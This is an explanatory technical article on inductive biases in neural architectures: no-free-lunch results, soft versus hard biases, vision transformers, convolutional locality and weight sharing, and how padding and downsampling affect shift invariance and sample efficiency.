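# Inductive biases in neural architectures: locality, multi-scale features and how their benefits are measured

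## What is an inductive bias, and why does every learner need one?

An inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learning system prefer one generalisation over another. A program that learns from examples has to give answers for new inputs, and the examples alone do not determine those answers. Neural networks are built from layers of simple units, and much of the search for useful biases has focused on their architecture, or how the units are connected. Convolutional networks (CNNs), long the standard design for images, connect each unit to a small neighbourhood of the image and use the same weights at every position. This builds in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together and that position does not matter. Multi-scale designs add the assumption that structure appears at many sizes.

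The idea that learners need bias comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose 1980 report *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* used the word for any grounds, apart from consistency with the examples, on which a learner picks one rule rather than another. Consistency eliminates every rule that contradicts the examples, and bias guides the choice among the rules that remain. The term does not imply prejudice or error here. Gordon and desJardins started from Mitchell's definition in their 1995 survey and then broadened it.

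### Eight cases, five examples

Take a function of three true-or-false inputs, A, B and C, whose output is also true or false. It has 2³ = 8 possible inputs, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. Suppose a learner has seen five of the eight cases. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the output was 0 for the inputs 000, 001 and 010, and 1 for 101 and 110. Three cases remain unseen, and exactly 2³ = 8 functions still fit:

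| Rule that fits all five examples | 011 | 100 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, and exactly one of B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, and at least one of B and C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, unless B and C are both true | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly two inputs are true | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| At least two inputs are true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either A or "B and C", but not both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A, or "B and C", or both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

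On each unseen case, four of the rules give 0 and four give 1. Someone who likes rules with few inputs will choose "A", while someone who thinks of the inputs as votes will choose "at least two". These two rules give different outputs for 011 and 100, but both fit the examples. Choosing the simplest rule doesn't resolve this, because every rule in the table has a short description, and which one is shortest depends on the vocabulary. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) make the general point in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a change of encoding can turn a short hypothesis into a long one.

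In any finite problem, we can count the functions that fit the observations. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observed cases, which leave k^(n−m) functions that fit. With nineteen inputs, nineteen outputs and three observations, that is about 288 quintillion functions. At any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of the remaining functions give each possible output, so a learner that starts by treating all functions as equally likely learns nothing about the unseen cases, however carefully it updates its beliefs.

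### No free lunch

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) extended this kind of reasoning to learning algorithms in general, and the results became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) sets out a version with finitely many possible inputs and two possible labels. A learner is any fixed procedure that turns a training set into predictions, and it is scored by its off-training-set error, the share of wrong answers on inputs outside the training set. Every learner's error, averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight, is exactly one half. The table above shows why. Whichever row a learner picks, it makes no mistakes under one of the eight possible labellings, one mistake under three of them, two mistakes under another three, and three mistakes under the last,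 an average of one and a half mistakes in three cases.

The theorem requires a loss that counts mistakes. Wolpert noted in a 1995 working paper that some other losses, including squared error, do allow distinctions between learners in advance. Cross-validation is the standard practice of holding back part of the data and choosing whichever method does best on it. When the loss counts mistakes and results are averaged over all labellings, cross-validation performs no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

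The tie doesn't show that the two learners are equally good in practice, because it depends on treating every labelling of the unseen cases as equally likely. Under that assumption, past examples carry no information about new ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) denies that the theorems recommend such a distribution. He presents it as a mathematical tool and argues that a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems that arise.

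Real problems look nothing like uniform draws. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) describe the difference in terms of compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Almost all random strings are incompressible, and the chance of saving even 20 bits is below one in 500,000. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets, counting the network's size as part of the compressed file. This greatly shrank the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small images, and of most of the tabular datasets they tried.

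That shows the real world is not uniform. It doesn't show which learner to use, as Wolpert points out, because a non-uniform world could favour any of them. A track record can't supply the first bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat whole problems as the examples, and the same counting shows that success on past problems doesn't logically determine the result on the next one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that holds without any assumption about how problems are distributed: for every learner that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well.

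Researchers disagree about how general a useful bias can be. Goldblum and colleagues argue that one flexible learner with a bias toward simple functions can serve many domains. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned the nonlinear functions inside a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to one small algorithmic task at a time. The tuned versions learned their own tasks far better than the standard design, but few of the gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many versions did worse than the standard design. On natural language, the gains were smaller but transferred better. So a broadly useful bias seems possible, though with somewhat worse performance on narrow problems.

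### Where a bias can sit

A fully connected network (FCN) is the usual baseline for images because its architecture assumes so little about them. Each unit takes a weighted sum of every unit in the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so a first layer of 1,000 units needs about three million weights. Nothing in this design marks two pixels as neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the task exactly as hard for an untrained FCN to learn.

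The optimiser and the starting weights also matter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small batch of examples, works out how the error on that batch would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this with a fresh batch, often many thousands of times. When a network has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights may fit the examples perfectly, and the starting weights and the steps the optimiser takes determine which setting training reaches.

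A model with two weights shows how initialisation can determine which solution a learner finds. Let the prediction be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and train on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Because both inputs equal 1, each SGD step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), and at (2, 0) if it starts from (1, −1). For the new input (1, 0), the two trained models predict 1 and 2 respectively, although only their initialisation differed. Starting from zero also gives the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a general result of this kind for linear regression. Deep networks are harder to analyse, but they also have biases before training starts. Goldblum and colleagues found that randomly initialised language models already gave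 higher probability to simple number sequences.

Data augmentation puts the bias into the training set. The designer adds flipped, cropped or slightly shifted copies of the images and keeps their labels. The assumption that a mirrored cat is still a cat comes from the designer, not from observed data.

A network can be pre-trained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on the task of interest. Whatever it carries over from pre-training acts as a bias in the second task. Baxter (1996), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, discusses a bound for learning n related tasks together through a shared representation. Under this bound, the number of examples needed per task grows at most in proportion to a + b/n, where a reflects the difficulty of a single task once the right representation is known, and b the difficulty of finding that representation.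 The b/n term shrinks as n grows because all the tasks contribute examples for finding the representation. Baxter cautions that this is only an upper limit, so by itself it doesn't prove that learning tasks together saves examples. Language models combine several of these sources of bias. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) lists their attention mechanism, their encoding of word positions, the way they split text into pieces, and the objective and data of pre-training.

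### Hard and soft biases

A hard bias makes some functions impossible to represent, while a soft bias only makes training less likely to arrive at them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the convolutional network as an example of a hard bias. It is a fully connected network with most of the connections deleted and many of the remaining weights forced to be equal. The soft version would keep all the connections and add a penalty to the training error. The penalty grows with any weight that a convolutional network would lack, and with any difference between weights that it would share. With enough evidence in the data, the network can still depart from the convolutional pattern despite the penalty.

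Wilson argues that soft biases are generally better than hard ones, since data may obey a symmetry only approximately. In his running example, curve fitting, a straight line or a parabola is a hard restriction. The soft alternative is a high-order polynomial whose coefficients w_j carry a penalty γ^j·w_j², with γ greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more. With γ = 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁵ is 32,768 times the penalty on an equally large constant term. In Wilson's tests on three toy problems, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty matched or beat both a plain parabola and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial at every size of training set. He also cites work in which networks with a soft preference for symmetry often did as well as strictly symmetric networks where the symmetry was exact, and much better where it was approximate or absent.

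The theory behind this also shows how a bias saves data. Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given error. Give every function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For n independent examples and an error between 0 and 1, a bound that Wilson relies on holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

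A hard bias that allows M functions and weights them equally sets P(h) = 1/M. Keeping the last term below 0.05 with 95% confidence then takes about 3,360 examples for a class of a million functions and about 1,980 for a class of a thousand. A soft bias spreads the weights unevenly over a far larger class, and the guarantee is tight whenever training ends on a function with a high weight.

But the bound holds for any weights fixed in advance, including ones that rank absurd functions first. Its usefulness depends on whether some function with a high weight also fits the data, which is a fact about the world. Ebtekar and colleagues similarly caution that a soft preference over a universal class can avoid a poor fit to the training data, but cannot guarantee good predictions unless the preference suits the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues object more broadly to explanations that call a network's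 preference "simplicity" and treat the name as a reason to expect success. Wilson makes a good case for flexible models with preferences, but experiments are still needed to find out which preferences suit images.

### Patches and attention

The main alternative to the convolutional network in such experiments is the vision transformer (ViT). In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) built it with as few assumptions about images as they could. It cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide. With P = 16, a 224 by 224 image becomes 196 patches of 768 numbers each. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's place in the sequence.

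Attention then mixes the patches. The network uses learned linear maps to compute a query, a key and a value from each patch's vector. It compares each patch's query with the keys of all the patches, converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted average of the values to the patch's vector. A small FCN then processes each patch separately. The "Base" model repeats these two steps through 12 layers and has 86 million learned weights. From the first layer on, every patch can use information from every other patch, however far apart they are. The model uses patches because comparing all pairs of 196 patches takes about 38,000 comparisons, whereas comparing all pairs of pixels would take 2.5 billion.

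Some image-specific bias remains. Each patch groups neighbouring pixels, and the small FCN processes every patch in the same way. However, the position vectors initially contain no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data which patches are next to each other.

### Why a better score is hard to interpret

One architecture may beat another on a test set because its built-in assumptions suit images, so it learns a better function among those that fit the training data. It may instead be easier to optimise, so that SGD reaches a low training error in the time allowed but fails to find an equally good fit that the other network could represent. Or it may have had more weights, data or computation.

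These causes often occur together. The tuned transformers of Teney and colleagues learned four-digit addition and a nested arithmetic task two to three times faster than the standard design, which looks like easier optimisation. They also eliminated test errors that the standard transformer made on the nested task despite fitting its training data perfectly, so that part of the gain can't come from lower training error.

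The vision transformer raises the same difficulty at a larger scale. Its "Huge" version scored 88.55% on the ImageNet image-classification test, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network pre-trained on the same 300 million images. It also took about a quarter of the computation to pre-train. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that this kind of efficiency may depend on the training schedule, the optimiser and the penalty on large weights as well as on the architecture. Researchers can credit a gain to an architecture's assumptions only if they hold these other factors fixed or measure how much each contributes.

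## What does a convolutional layer assume about its input?

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, across its input and takes a weighted sum at each position. For a one-dimensional input x and a filter f of width 2k + 1, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, write the output at position t as

y[t] = Σ f[j] · x[t − j], summed over j from −k to k

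A filter with f[−1] = 1, f[0] = 0 and f[1] = −1 computes y[t] = x[t+1] − x[t−1]. On a row of pixels with brightness 2, 2, 2, 7, 7, 7, 2, 2, the output is 0, 5, 5, 0, −5, −5 at the six positions where the whole window fits. This filter detects edges because its output is zero where the brightness is constant, positive where it rises and negative where it falls. In a network, training sets the weights, so nobody has to design the detector by hand.

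Images add a second dimension and several channels, which are the numbers stored at each position, such as red, green and blue. A filter covers a small square of positions and all the input channels. Each filter produces one output channel, and these channels together form a feature map, a grid with one vector at each position. As in a fully connected network, the layer adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple nonlinear function.

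### Counting the weights

Suppose a layer maps a 32 by 32 colour image to 64 channels at the same resolution. It has 3,072 input numbers and 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 output units. The number of weights depends on which inputs each unit connects to and whether units share weights. A locally connected network (LCN) is intermediate between the fully connected and convolutional designs, because its units receive input from small neighbourhoods but each position has its own weights.

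| Layer | What each unit reads | Weights, leaving out the added constants |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All 3,072 numbers | 3,072 × 65,536 = 201,326,592 |
| Locally connected | A 3 by 3 window in 3 channels, or 27 numbers | 27 × 65,536 = 1,769,472 |
| Convolutional | The same 27 numbers, with weights shared across positions | 27 × 64 = 1,728 |

Locality therefore reduces the number of weights by a factor of about 114, and weight sharing reduces it by a further factor of 1,024, the number of positions. Both factors grow with the image size. At 224 by 224 pixels they would be about 5,575 and 50,176, while the convolution would still need 1,728 weights. Weight sharing doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic. The locally connected and convolutional layers both do about 1.77 million multiplications per 32 by 32 image.

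Each saving depends on an assumption. Locality assumes that the patterns worth detecting at this layer fit inside a 3 by 3 window, and weight sharing assumes that the same patterns are worth detecting at every position. LeCun and Bengio argue in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series* that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful across all of it. Both assumptions are hard biases within a single layer. For example, no setting of the 1,728 weights can make an output depend on a pixel ten columns away.

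### Equivariance and invariance

Weight sharing makes convolution equivariant to translation, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. If the input is shifted by s, x[t − s] replaces x[t], and the new output is Σ f[j] · x[t − s − j], which is y[t − s], the old output shifted by s. Applying a nonlinear function to each value separately preserves this property, so a stack of such layers has it too. In the edge example, moving the bright block one pixel to the right moves all the responses one pixel to the right without changing their sizes.

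A classifier usually needs invariance instead, since a cat should get the same label wherever it appears in the image. Global pooling provides this by taking the average or maximum of each channel over all positions. The shifted feature map contains the same numbers in different places, so its average and maximum stay the same. Azulay and Weiss (2018) emphasise in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that this guarantee holds for any pattern, including one that resembles nothing in the training set. It requires the network to apply the filter at every position and lose nothing at the borders, and most practical networks violate both conditions.

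A convolutional layer provides no such guarantee for rotation or changes of size. For example, a filter that detects vertical edges will not detect the same edges after the image is rotated by 90 degrees, because they are now horizontal.

### From small windows to whole images

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect it. For a plain stack of layers, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width as

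r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁, summed over the layers l

Here kₗ is the filter width in layer l, and sₗ is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves between consecutive outputs. Three 3 by 3 layers with stride 1 give a width of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. With stride 2 in each layer, every step in a later layer covers more of the original image, so the width becomes 1 + 2 + (2 × 2) + (2 × 4) = 15 pixels. The third layer's own stride changes the spacing of its outputs, but not the width each one covers.

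In a deep network, a unit's receptive field, the part of the input that can affect it, can be wider than the whole image. The software library *receptive field* lists widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152, convolutional networks of 50 and 152 layers from a widely used family. Their usual input is only 224 pixels wide, so units in the last layer can depend on all of it. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that, in practice, most of the influence comes from the middle of the field, falling off from the centre along a bell curve and covering only a fraction of the theoretical width. So although locality is a hard limit within each layer, across a deep network it works more like a preference for nearby pixels.

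### From the cat's visual system to zip codes

The idea of local connections came partly from biology. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual system that each respond to a small region of the visual field. In the early 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima used a similar arrangement in the Neocognitron, a layered network for recognising characters. Azulay and Weiss quote his statement that its final response is "not affected by the shift in position of the stimulus pattern at all". He also reported that moving, resizing or slightly deforming a character left the output unchanged, even for characters the network had not been trained on.

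The Neocognitron organised itself without using labels to correct its errors. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) instead trained a convolutional network by back-propagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The input was a 16 by 16 image of a digit from a US zip code, and the network had ten output units, one per digit. In earlier work, the first few layers had used hand-chosen weights. LeCun and colleagues argued that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many parameters to generalise correctly, so they aimed to minimise the number of free parameters without giving up too much computational power. The network's error rate was 1% with about 9% of the digits rejected as too doubtful to classify.

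Another paper from 1989, *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits*, disputed this reasoning. In its experiments, the number and arrangement of connections had surprisingly little effect on generalisation, and a large and representative training sample appeared to matter most. Local fields with shared weights did lead the network to develop detectors resembling those in the visual cortex, so the design changed what the network learned. It was still unclear whether the design also reduced the number of training examples needed.

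### Borders reveal position

At the edge of an image, part of the filter's window has no pixels under it. The usual remedy is zero padding, which surrounds the image with zeros so that the output is the same size as the input. But the padding also gives the network information about where things are in the image.

A filter that copies each pixel one place to the left, y[t] = x[t+1], moves a single bright pixel at the right end of a row one place further in. It moves the same pixel at the left end off the grid, so the response is lost. The maximum over all positions is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, even though the pattern is identical. Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network with a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling to classify whether an identical patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image. It classified them perfectly, whereas a translation-invariant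 network would have done no better than chance.

In a second experiment, the network had to tell whether a red block was to the left or right of a green one. During training, one class always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom, although height was irrelevant to the task. The test images either kept these positions or swapped them.

| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, positions as in training | Accuracy, positions swapped |
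|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With ordinary zero padding, the network learned mostly the height of the blocks. Wrap-around padding prevents this by filling each border with pixels from the opposite side, but it puts false content next to real content. The wider padding adds enough zeros for every weight in the filter to be applied to every pixel. Kayhan and van Gemert found that it also raised ImageNet accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training images per class, though it made little difference with the full dataset.

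The border's effect reaches far into the image, because large receptive fields include the border from almost anywhere. An 18-layer ResNet could still classify location 128 pixels from the border, and every pixel in a 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of one. A network with a 33-pixel receptive field could not classify location far from the border.

Networks trained for ordinary classification also encode position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze such networks and trained a small additional layer to turn their feature maps into a smooth ramp from left to right, whatever the picture showed. The output's correlation with the correct ramp was 0.742 for VGG16, a plain 16-layer network, and 0.933 for ResNet-152. With the additional layer applied directly to raw pixels, the correlation was only 0.012. Even on blank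 white images, the two networks' correlations were 0.873 and 0.994, so objects in the picture can't explain these results.

Removing the padding from VGG16 cut its correlation from 0.742 to 0.381. That comparison is confounded, because the network was trained with padding and removing it disturbs everything else the network computes. A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion, since adding one ring of zeros to the small layer alone raised its correlation from 0.012 to 0.274.

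Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, concluded from a larger study that networks without padding cannot encode position. This can be true even though the network without padding in the first row of the table relied on position completely, because the two tests measured different outputs. Without padding, every unit applies the same function to a full window of real pixels, so its position can't be determined from its value alone. But fewer windows cover the pixels near an edge, so a result pooled over the whole image can still depend on where the pattern was. Padded networks also keep position information after pooling. According to *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), they encode it across their channels, which stay separate when values are averaged over the grid.

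### Downsampling breaks the guarantee

Most convolutional networks also shrink their feature maps as they go, by using a stride greater than 1 or by pooling small windows. This saves computation, widens receptive fields and supplies the levels of the pyramids that multi-scale designs use. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, shows the cost with eight numbers. Max pooling with width 2 and stride 2 keeps the larger number in each successive pair:

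- 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1
- the same signal shifted by one place becomes 1, 1, 1, 1

The totals are 2 and 4, so even averaging over all positions can't restore invariance. This is aliasing, where samples too far apart to capture a fine pattern produce a false coarse one. Aliasing also makes wheels in films sometimes appear to turn backwards.

Exact invariance holds only for shifts that are a multiple of the network's total downsampling factor. Azulay and Weiss put that factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, so the network is exactly invariant to only one in 3,600 possible shifts. They then moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by a single pixel and checked whether each network's top prediction changed. When they first shrank the pictures and placed them in a larger frame, the prediction changed in up to about 30% of cases. For crops like those used in training, the rate was between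 5% and 14% for VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, depending on the network and the software package it came from. The lower range is the better guide to ordinary photographs, but it is still high for a change that no person would notice.

Training on randomly shifted crops did not make the networks fully invariant to shifts. They were almost perfectly stable on images resembling their training photographs, in which the subject tends to be large and central, but unstable on unusual images. Much of their invariance must therefore have come from the training data.

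Zhang proposed adding a blur between the two operations of max pooling. The layer takes the maximum at every position, smooths the result with a small fixed filter, and then discards some positions. In the example above, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same total. In ResNet-50, the blur raised consistency, which is how often two random shifts of an image receive the same label, from 89.20% to 91.31%. It also raised accuracy from 76.16% to 77.04% and added no learned weights. Doubling the depth to 101 layers improved consistency by only 0.6 points.

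When Zhang let training adjust a five-wide blur filter on CIFAR-10, accuracy held steady but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Training could have left the filter unchanged, but the objective did not reward consistency. In this case, fixing the bias worked better than letting training adjust it, at least for consistency.

The blur only partly fixes the problem. Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred networks on small pictures in a larger frame, and a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions. They blame the nonlinear functions, which can create new fine detail after the blur has removed the old. In their example, two copies of a signal become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0 after blurring and sampling. Both add up to 8, but a threshold that removes values below 5 erases the first and leaves only the 6 in the second.

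Other remedies aim for exactness. A network that never downsamples was perfectly invariant on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as its downsampling counterpart, but it requires a great deal of computation for large images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead chooses which positions to keep based on the feature map, so the sampling grid moves with the image. In tests with wrap-around borders, where a shifted image loses nothing at its edges, this gives perfect invariance without any blur. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) proves that its pooling step is equivariant but notes that several in a row may not be.

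Despite these leaks, convolutional networks come closer to equivariance than the main alternatives. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert, 2023) compared intermediate feature maps before and after shifting the image, and found more translation equivariance in four convolutional networks than in a vision transformer and a related patch-based design. The more equivariant models also tended to be more accurate on ImageNet, though six models are too few to establish much.

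### When the assumptions don't fit

Position can help a network identify objects. Skies are usually at the top of a photograph and sofas near the bottom, and Kayhan and van Gemert agree that a network should use location where it separates the classes. Islam and colleagues trained VGG16 with and without zero padding on semantic segmentation, which assigns an object class to every pixel. Without padding, the standard score, based on the overlap between predicted and true regions, fell from 23.1% to 12.3%. Removing padding also shrinks the feature maps and weakens the treatment of the borders, so lost position may not account for the whole drop. Still, strict invariance to position would be the wrong aim for a task like this, and a designer can supply position as an additional input.

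Locality fails more completely if someone shuffles the pixels of every image in the same way. The task becomes no harder for a fully connected network, but a convolution's 3 by 3 window then contains pixels from unrelated parts of the scene. After a random shuffle of a 32 by 32 image, an interior pixel keeps an average of about 0.06 neighbours out of its original eight. Weight sharing fails as well, because adjacent pixels may come from opposite corners of the original image in one place and from the same object in another.

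Kang and Rocha Neto (2025) prove in *Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* that convolution is a special case of a general operation that picks a set of neighbours for each position and takes a weighted sum over them. Convolution picks the neighbours by distance on the grid, while attention picks them by the similarity of their contents. Shuffling an image's pixels changes the distances between them but not their values, so it changes which pixels a convolution combines.

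## How many training examples do locality and weight sharing save?

A convolutional network (CNN) is a fully connected network (FCN) with many weights removed or tied, so a wide enough FCN can represent anything a CNN can. The CNN's advantage must therefore come from which function training finds among the many that fit the examples. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, point out that this made the advantage hard to prove, because the standard lower bounds of learning theory must hold for any training algorithm, including one that makes the FCN imitate a CNN.

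Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, trained convolutional and fully-connected networks of many widths and depths on CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks were more accurate whatever the number of weights, so that number doesn't explain their advantage either.

### Learning every rotation at once

Li and colleagues' proof relies on a symmetry of the training process. An image of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and a rotation of that space replaces each number with a weighted sum of all of them. The result usually looks like noise, not like a turned picture.

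Linear regression shows why an FCN is indifferent to such rotations. With the training inputs as the columns of a matrix X, the targets in y and a step size η, gradient descent repeats the update

w ← w − ηX(Xᵀw − y)

A second learner can be given the same task with every input and the starting weights rotated by the same rotation U. The predictions don't change, because (UX)ᵀ(Uw) = Xᵀw, and the update is also rotated by U. The second learner's weights therefore remain a rotated copy of the first's, and the two give the same answers when the second learner's test inputs are rotated too. In a deep FCN, the same argument applies to each unit in the first layer, so the later layers receive identical inputs. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, rotating them doesn't change their distribution, so SGD must do equally well, on average, on a task and on every rotated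 version of it.

For example, suppose each input has a single non-zero entry, either +1 or −1, and the label is that entry's sign. Because of the symmetry, an FCN's prediction for a test input can depend only on that input's inner products with the training inputs. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half the positions are unseen. A test input whose non-zero entry is in an unseen position has an inner product of zero with every training input, so the prediction for it is no better than chance, and the FCN's overall error rate is at least 1/4. A network that applies one shared weight to every position and sums the results can learn the rule from a single example.

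In the main result of Li and colleagues, each input is d numbers of Gaussian noise, and the label indicates whether the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. To get below a certain fixed error, an FCN needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as d², while a two-layer CNN needs a number that does not depend on d. The d² comes from the d(d − 1)/2 adjustable angles of a rotation in d dimensions. Each label supplies at most one bit of information, so finding roughly the right rotation takes a number of labels proportional to the number of angles.

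The bound holds for an FCN of any depth or width, with or without momentum or a penalty on squared weights. It doesn't hold for Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, because that rescaling depends on the choice of axes. An FCN trained with Adam still treats all reorderings of the inputs alike, which gives a weaker result. In one task, a row of 1,000 pixels is black except for two white ones, and the learner must tell whether these are adjacent or separated by one pixel. Any learner that treats all reorderings alike needs at least 100 examples to bring its expected error down to one in four. A two-layer CNN that fits nine examples has a 99% probability of making no errors.

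### Separating locality from weight sharing

That comparison changes locality and weight sharing together. Wang and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, added the locally connected network, which has the first property but not the second. Their input consists of 4d Gaussian numbers, and the target is

h(x) = (1/d) · [Σ (x²₂ᵢ₋₁ − x²₂ᵢ), summed over i from 1 to d] · [the same sum over the second half of the input]

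with very large values clipped. In other words, the function takes neighbouring pairs, subtracts one square from the other, adds up the differences within each half, and multiplies the two totals. It suits locality because the sums can be built up from neighbours, and it suits weight sharing because every pair gets the same treatment.

| Network | Changes to the input that make no difference to training | Order of examples needed | With d = 1,000 |
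|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | Any rotation | At least d² | 1,000,000 |
| LCN | Swapping the two numbers in any pair | d | 1,000 |
| CNN | No comparable symmetry | At most log² d | About 48 |

Weight sharing explains the middle row. The filters are two numbers wide, so each pair has its own weights in an LCN's first layer. Standard initialisation draws both weights of a pair from the same distribution, so swapping the two numbers of a pair in every image makes the task no harder or easier for the LCN. But the swap reverses the sign of that pair's contribution to the target. The LCN therefore has to learn a separate sign for each of the 2d pairs, which takes on the order of d labels. The CNN applies one filter to every pair, so it has to learn the sign only once.

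The figures in the last column omit constants and some logarithmic factors, which can be large. For example, the full guarantee for the LCN is proportional to d·log⁴ d, and log⁴ d is about 2,300 when d is 1,000. The column therefore shows how the requirements grow with input size, but it can't be used to calculate how many images to collect. The lower bounds are also proportional to the variance of the label noise, so they are zero, and therefore uninformative, for noiseless data.

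The lower and upper bounds also rest on different assumptions about training. The lower bounds apply to networks trained by SGD (and, for the LCN, by Adam too), while the upper bounds apply to whichever network minimises the training error plus a penalty on the weights. Wang and Wu do not prove that SGD finds that network.

A deep CNN can learn long-range patterns even with small filters. If the target depends on only a few of the d inputs, a CNN with downsampling needs on the order of log² d training examples, even when those few are at opposite ends of the input. In a test with 4,096 inputs and 400 training examples, a six-layer CNN learned both short-range and long-range targets of this kind. A two-layer fully connected network fitted the same examples but failed on new ones.

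### A pattern that can move

The targets above depend on how the two halves of the input compare or interact, whereas a cat can appear anywhere in a photograph. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) object in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* that such targets do not capture what makes vision local or translation-invariant. They divide an image into k patches of d numbers each and fill it with Gaussian noise of variance σ². They then add an unknown pattern to one randomly chosen patch. The label is +1 if the pattern is unchanged and −1 if its sign is reversed.

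Ignoring constants and logarithms, an FCN needs at least σ²k²d examples, an LCN needs between σ²kd and σ²k(k + d), and a CNN needs at most σ²(k + d). The vision transformer described earlier divides an image into k = 196 patches of d = 768 numbers each. With those values and a noise variance of σ² = 1, these bounds become at least about 29.5 million examples for the FCN, between about 151,000 and 189,000 for the LCN, and at most 964 for the CNN.

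An FCN needs a factor of k more examples to find out which inputs form a patch, and another factor of k to learn the pattern separately in each patch. Locality removes the first factor, and weight sharing removes the second because an example with the pattern in one patch helps the network recognise it in all of them. The remaining d comes from learning the pattern itself, and Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the k added to it comes from their method of analysis.

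Their upper bounds apply to a form of gradient descent that has the symmetries the lower bounds assume, so their comparison avoids the mismatch in Wang and Wu's. The networks are still simple, with one hidden layer and an activation function chosen to suppress weak noise. Each image also contains exactly one pattern, aligned with a patch boundary.

### Why some results credit locality alone

Weight sharing saves no training examples when the pattern never moves. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz study labels that depend on k consecutive bits of an n-bit input, always in the same position. When k is about log n, gradient descent learns any such rule in a reasonable time with either a CNN or an LCN. The central step of the proof does not use weight sharing.

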